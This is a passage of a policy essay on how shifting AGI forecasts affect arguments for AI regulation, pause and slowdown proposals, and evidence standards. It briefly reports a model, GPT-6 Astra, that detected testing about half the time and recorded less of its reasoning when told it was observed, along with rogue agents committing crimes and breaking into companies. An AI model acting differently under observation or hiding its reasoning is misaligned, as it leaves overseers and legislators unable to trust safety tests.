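California's SB 53 imposes legal duties that the voluntary policies lack. A large developer must publish a safety framework, can be fined for failing to follow it, and must publish its reasons within 30 days if it materially changes it. But each company writes its own framework. Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Amodei's reply,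 a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting SB 53 and filtering biology questions aggressively. Those costs were real, but they don't address Calvin's point that a company has a reason to promise less if it can be fined for breaking its promises.

Some of Amodei's newest commitments are easier to check than others. He will extend the delay past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but outsiders can't tell from that commitment what would satisfy the company. He has also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help improve its successors. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems could check this, though the company is starting well below the 60 to 90 days he recommends in the same essay.

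## What a changed criterion implies for positions on AI governance

Critics seldom dig up an old forecast because they care about forecasting. They usually want to discredit what the forecaster recommends, with an argument in three steps:

1. This person's forecast failed, or they changed a criterion to save it.
2. The policy they recommend rests on that forecast.
3. So the policy has lost support.

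Critics tend to argue at length that the forecast failed but assume that the policy depends on it, and that assumption is usually the flaw in their argument.

A failed prediction weakens the case for an AI policy only to the extent that the case relied on it. Suppose an advocate of regulation predicts that AI will cause a serious harm by a certain date, and the harm doesn't occur. If the prediction was the only argument, governments have less reason to regulate. If the advocate also described harm that AI was already causing, the case is nearly as strong as before. If the advocate now says they meant a later date, governments should trust their predictions less, but still need to examine the evidence for the risk.

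When a witness moves the goalposts, the damage is greatest if a legislator can't judge the technical case and relies on the witness's word. A legislator who has examined the witness's reasons has to discard only the reasons that depended on the forecast.

Whether a rule is worth having also depends on its cost. The yearly cost should be less than the yearly chance of a disaster, times the share of that chance the rule removes, times the loss the disaster would cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that inspections of AI companies cost $1 billion a year and remove a tenth of the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. They break even if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. A shutdown that costs $200 billion a year and removes nine-tenths of the chance breaks even at 200 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 22%. Someone who lowers her estimate from 30% to 5% should give up the shutdown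 and keep the inspections, while someone who goes from 5% to 3% has no reason to change her mind about either.

### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan fit an opposite version of the three steps only at first glance. In August 2025 they argued that the doomers had been wrong about the pace of AI, while their administration was loosening the rules. But Sacks's post, as Marginal Revolution reprinted it, contains no explicit argument about regulating AI. He wrote that the likeliest bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power", which would worry him at any speed of progress. The administration also gave a different reason for light rules. Its December 2025 order, as quoted by Fortune, said American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" for the sake of global dominance.

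Krishnan relied more directly on slow progress when he called the notion of imminent AGI wrong and harmful. Daniel Kokotajlo told Obsolete that the two men's posts were "deranged and/or dishonest", but it is enough to object that AGI could fail to arrive within two or three years and still arrive within ten. One disappointing release can count against the short forecast, but a government that plans as if AGI were decades away needs evidence for that longer forecast.

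Events in 2026 cast doubt on part of what Sacks had written. He was right that no company would leave the others behind, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing closely in the autumn. But he had also said that models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives, which the Hugging Face attack makes doubtful. He had said that self-improvement was not happening, and METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's own development counts against that, though faster progress is not yet a take-off.

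Some of his former colleagues reconsidered the light-touch approach because Anthropic's Mythos and other models were good at finding security flaws, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. In June Trump signed an order for voluntary government access to new models before release. Sacks, who had left his post as czar, had persuaded him to delay it because he feared a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. The final version gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

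Krishnan's work moved in the same direction. In May he helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. He left the White House at the end of June. He has not prominently withdrawn his 2025 claim about imminent AGI.

Sacks kept his conclusion but gave different reasons for it. The partisan site Freedom Bunker, in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), quotes him in May 2025 calling loss of control a legitimate worry but saying people were hyping it to a level "there's simply no evidence for". In August 2026 he attacked a proposed federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and said China would win if the US adopted it. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up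 to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and the risks were manageable. By November he was assuming superintelligence. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes his prediction that Democrats would use model approvals to build a censorship regime, "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here".

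He did not move the goalposts here, because he had already given both reasons, state power and the race with China, in August 2025. But his argument from slow progress no longer supports his position, and he should say so. He also defended the government in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone for about three weeks. He can argue that a national security emergency differs from routine approval, but he accepted that the government may sometimes keep a model off the market, and he now needs to explain when it may do so.

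### Doubters who want more rules

Gary Marcus is the clearest example of someone whose support for AI regulation does not depend on a forecast of AGI. He doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but in April 2023 he and the researcher Anka Reuel proposed an international agency for AI, and a month later he asked the Senate for a regulator that would review systems before wide release, much as the government reviews drugs. He also signed the pause letter. His reasons include misinformation, cybercrime and the use of unreliable machines for serious work. Mistakes make an AI more dangerous in a weapon, so his low opinion of the technology is itself a reason to regulate it.

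If Marcus is wrong about capability, his case for a regulator probably gets stronger. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". In a passage of the essay drafted in summer 2025, he argues that the conversation about AGI risk "only becomes relevant if they can outcompete human scientists and technologists". By that standard, the mathematical results of 2026 have made the conversation at least partly relevant. He can reply that mathematics is only one field, but since he set the condition, he should say how many fields would meet it.

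David Karpf, who studies political communication, also separates the two questions. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders who warn of superintelligence are sincere, but does not think their sincerity is a reason for anyone else to believe them. He still doesn't trust the companies to restrain themselves. A legislator could agree with him on all of this and vote for outside controls.

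Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a more developed position of this kind. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change society over decades because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt even powerful inventions. They oppose non-proliferation, meaning rules that keep strong models in few hands, because it concentrates power and fails badly once a model leaks. They prefer resilience, or preparing society to absorb harm, for instance by strengthening computer defenses, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

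Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to costly rules partly on democratic grounds. It argues that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection matters most for extinction, because if *L* in the formula is the whole human future, almost any value of *p* seems to justify almost any cost, and the policy then depends on an estimate of *p* that nobody can justify.

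The case for resilience does not depend much on slow progress. If open models follow the best closed ones by four to eight months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, a restriction gives defenders several months to prepare, and they need to use that time whether AI is advancing quickly or not. A harm too large for any society to absorb would weaken the case. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of such a harm is too speculative to justify sweeping restrictions, and this is their real disagreement with Yudkowsky.

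Some people's policy positions do depend on what AI can do, though. The writer Erik Hoel worried about AI early on, then became more skeptical after using GPT-4 regularly. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), he lists what changed his mind, including AI's solutions to open mathematical problems and the crimes that rogue agents had committed over the summer. He says political inaction was justifiable while nobody knew whether the claims about AI would prove true. Now he wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies, "Not later, not in a year. Now." He had tied his patience to his doubts, so he had to give it up when they went away, and he did so openly.

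### People who want to stop, and one who doesn't

Most advocates of a pause or a treaty argue from uncertainty. They say nobody knows how to control a superhuman system or when one will arrive, and that governments need time to prepare. A later date gives governments more time, but they still need to prepare. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers Obsolete interviewed after GPT-5, said, "Thank God we have more time." Yudkowsky and Soares claim certainty about the outcome, but they don't give a date either. Only evidence about control, such as a method that kept working as models became much more capable, could weaken their case for a ban.

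Paul Christiano's recent call for a pause is more vulnerable to a failed forecast. According to a Japanese report on Head Topics, *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, he said in November 2026 that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and urged companies to stop some of their capabilities work until it is safe. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking for himself. A year without superintelligence would weaken his argument for stopping immediately but would not affect his older arguments about control.

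The pseudonymous writer wolajacy believes in rapid progress as much as Christiano does but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that a pause would therefore cause a possibly permanent AI winter. The post treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Its weakest step is the claim about investors. Companies halted some training for weeks in 2026 without causing a winter, though that is little evidence about the effects of a pause lasting several years.

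| Who | Belief about capability | Preferred rules | What the rules mainly rest on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacks | No take-off (2025); speaks of superintelligence as coming (2026) | No federal approval of models; companies answer for safety | Race with China, fear of state control |
| Krishnan | Imminent AGI disproved (2025) | Light rules, voluntary government testing | American dominance, and slow progress in 2025 |
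| Marcus | Language models will not soon reach AGI | A regulator and an international agency | Harm from unreliable systems, need for time |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Powerful, but slow to spread | Resilience instead of non-proliferation | Uncertainty, and the cost of restrictions |
| Karpf | Doubts superintelligence is near | No reliance on self-restraint | Distrust of the industry |
| Hoel | Skeptical after GPT-4, alarmed in 2026 | Immediate government control | The events of 2026 |
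| Amodei | Powerful AI very soon | Slower development, outside evaluators | Speed, and competition between companies |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Pause on some capability research | Speed, and lack of control |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superhuman AI at an unknown date | An international ban | No known way to control it |
| wolajacy | Superintelligence within reach | No pause | Fear that investment would not return |

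Beliefs about AI's capabilities don't determine which rules people support. Sacks in 2025 and Marcus both thought AGI was overhyped but wanted opposite rules, and Christiano and wolajacy likewise want opposite rules now.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Marcus criticizes the effects of the predictions as well as their accuracy. He argues that people who said AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead, by giving the companies free publicity, helping make them rich and convincing the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He partly blames this for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's clash with Anthropic, in which Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without humans in the loop. OpenAI then signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. He also fears that people will ignore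 the warnings when true AGI arrives.

The AI Now Institute reaches the same conclusion from different politics. It argues that talk of existential risk feeds the idea of an arms race with China and makes people more interested in AI. The best evidence is Sam Altman's February 2023 statement that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

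Altman's remark supports only part of what Marcus says. Altman was talking about people who took AGI seriously in the 2010s, when hardly anyone did, while Marcus is complaining about short timelines in the 2020s. By then the companies had their own reasons to promise AGI, and ChatGPT had shown investors that people would pay for it. Governments also pursue AI without being prompted by warnings of catastrophe. AI Now Institute itself describes how military hopes and fear of Japan drove the Reagan administration's 1980s Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent $1 billion.

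The warnings may also have had the opposite effect. The officials who reconsidered light-touch rules in 2026 were reacting to what Mythos could do, and years of warnings had plausibly prepared them to react. Nobody can rerun the decade without the warnings, so the size of either effect is a guess.

If Marcus is right, risk advocates should stop exaggerating, publish their uncertainty and avoid telling defense ministers that AI will decide the fate of nations. His criticism is about how they campaign for safety. It doesn't imply that the dangers are unreal or that the rules should be lighter, and Marcus doesn't believe either.

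### How much evidence is enough

People who demand evidence before regulating can move a goalpost too. The first full International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a group of mostly national governments, described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. AI abilities can appear in leaps, so governments may have to act before the evidence is in. Rules adopted early may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared for a danger that arrives quickly. The report mentions that governments can soften the dilemma by deciding in advance which safeguards new evidence will trigger, or by making developers show that a model is safe before release.

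Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* (2025) that AI policy should rest on evidence. They wanted policymakers to ask how much risk AI adds beyond existing technology, which uplift studies are designed to measure. They did not recommend waiting, and their proposals include encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

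In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already warned against setting the standard of evidence too high. They pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation. One tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "Doubt is our product". A government that acts only on strong evidence will also systematically neglect risks that are harder to study. The three proposed 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, such as registering models, documenting them and reporting incidents.

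The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want rules that make companies disclose more. They differ mainly over what to do about dangers that remain poorly understood even after disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues worry more that governments will act on guesses, while Casper and colleagues worry more that governments will never act.

The five questions apply to a standard of evidence as they do to a benchmark. Someone who says there isn't enough evidence should say in advance what would be enough. Sacks did not do this in May 2025, so when he called the risks manageable in 2026, after agents had broken into real companies, no one could show that he had changed his standard. Leaving the standard unstated makes it harder to criticize and less useful to a legislator.

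The evidence may also get worse as the models get better. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. She also reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Legislators rely on these tests whether they wait for proof of danger or demand proof of safety. When the tests are inconclusive, companies can release a model if the government has to prove danger, but not if they have to prove safety.

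### From a pause to a pace

The demands of risk advocates have changed with the models, and each version would need a different international agreement.

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, which was far too short for governments to negotiate a treaty. In practice, the pause would have been an agreement between a few companies, backed by national moratoriums. One advantage was that compliance would have been easier to check, because training runs larger than GPT-4's needed large, conspicuous data centers.

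In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized that letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Narrowing the target to superintelligence was a reasonable response after models stronger than GPT-4 turned out not to be catastrophic, and the 2023 letter had already named machines that might outsmart humans as a reason for concern. A critic could still say that the institute had raised its threshold, and explaining the change would have been fairer to readers. The demand also became longer, from six months to an indefinite period.

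Governments may find it easier to give up something nobody has. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. But inspectors can recognize a laser, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A treaty would therefore have to limit something measurable, such as training compute, and keep adjusting the limit. The statement's two conditions also have no defined threshold. A country that wanted the ban to last forever could always say that the scientific consensus was not broad enough, just as a company that wants no rules can always ask for more evidence. Negotiators would have to agree on who decides when the conditions are met.

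By September 2026 the best-known demand was to slow down AI development. Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, then industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, then global cooperation. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed in public, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented, and that Washington and Beijing did not take up the proposal. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reprints Sacks's response. He told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without new rules, and said that making regulation a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. He also thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement.

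It is a fair challenge, and Anthropic's delay of its next model partly meets it. But Rodriguez explains why voluntary slowdowns tend not to last. Each week a company holds back, a rival can take its customers, investors and researchers, so every company may want to slow down but none wants to go first. In 2025 Sacks praised this close competition as the reason things were going well, while Rodriguez sees it as the reason to have outside rules. Events in 2026 supported her view more than his.

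A slowdown is a smaller commitment for a government than a ban, because the government can speed up again if others cheat. But a slowdown is much harder to verify. Outsiders can tell when a data center is idle, but not whether it is training models at half speed or full speed. METR needed access inside Anthropic to measure the company's pace, and Anthropic still redacted much of the evidence. China and the United States would have to let each other's inspectors see at least as much.

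Calls for stronger measures resumed in November, when Representative Yassamin Ansari asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports her demand and Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Such deadlines may get a bill passed, but they are a poor basis for a treaty. Governments that sign because superintelligence is a year away will want to leave when the year is up. A treaty based on the fact that nobody can yet control such a system would give them a reason to stay until somebody can.

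Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, don't expect a treaty under present conditions. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls it a non-starter because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and says the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist. The brothers expect an AI disaster with a large death toll to push Trump and Xi into an emergency deal instead, and they want the means of enforcing it ready beforehand. This forecast could fail, since there might be no such disaster, or the first one might be too large to recover from. But research on verification would be useful for a pause, a ban or a slowdown, and the case for it does not depend on any prediction of when AGI will arrive.
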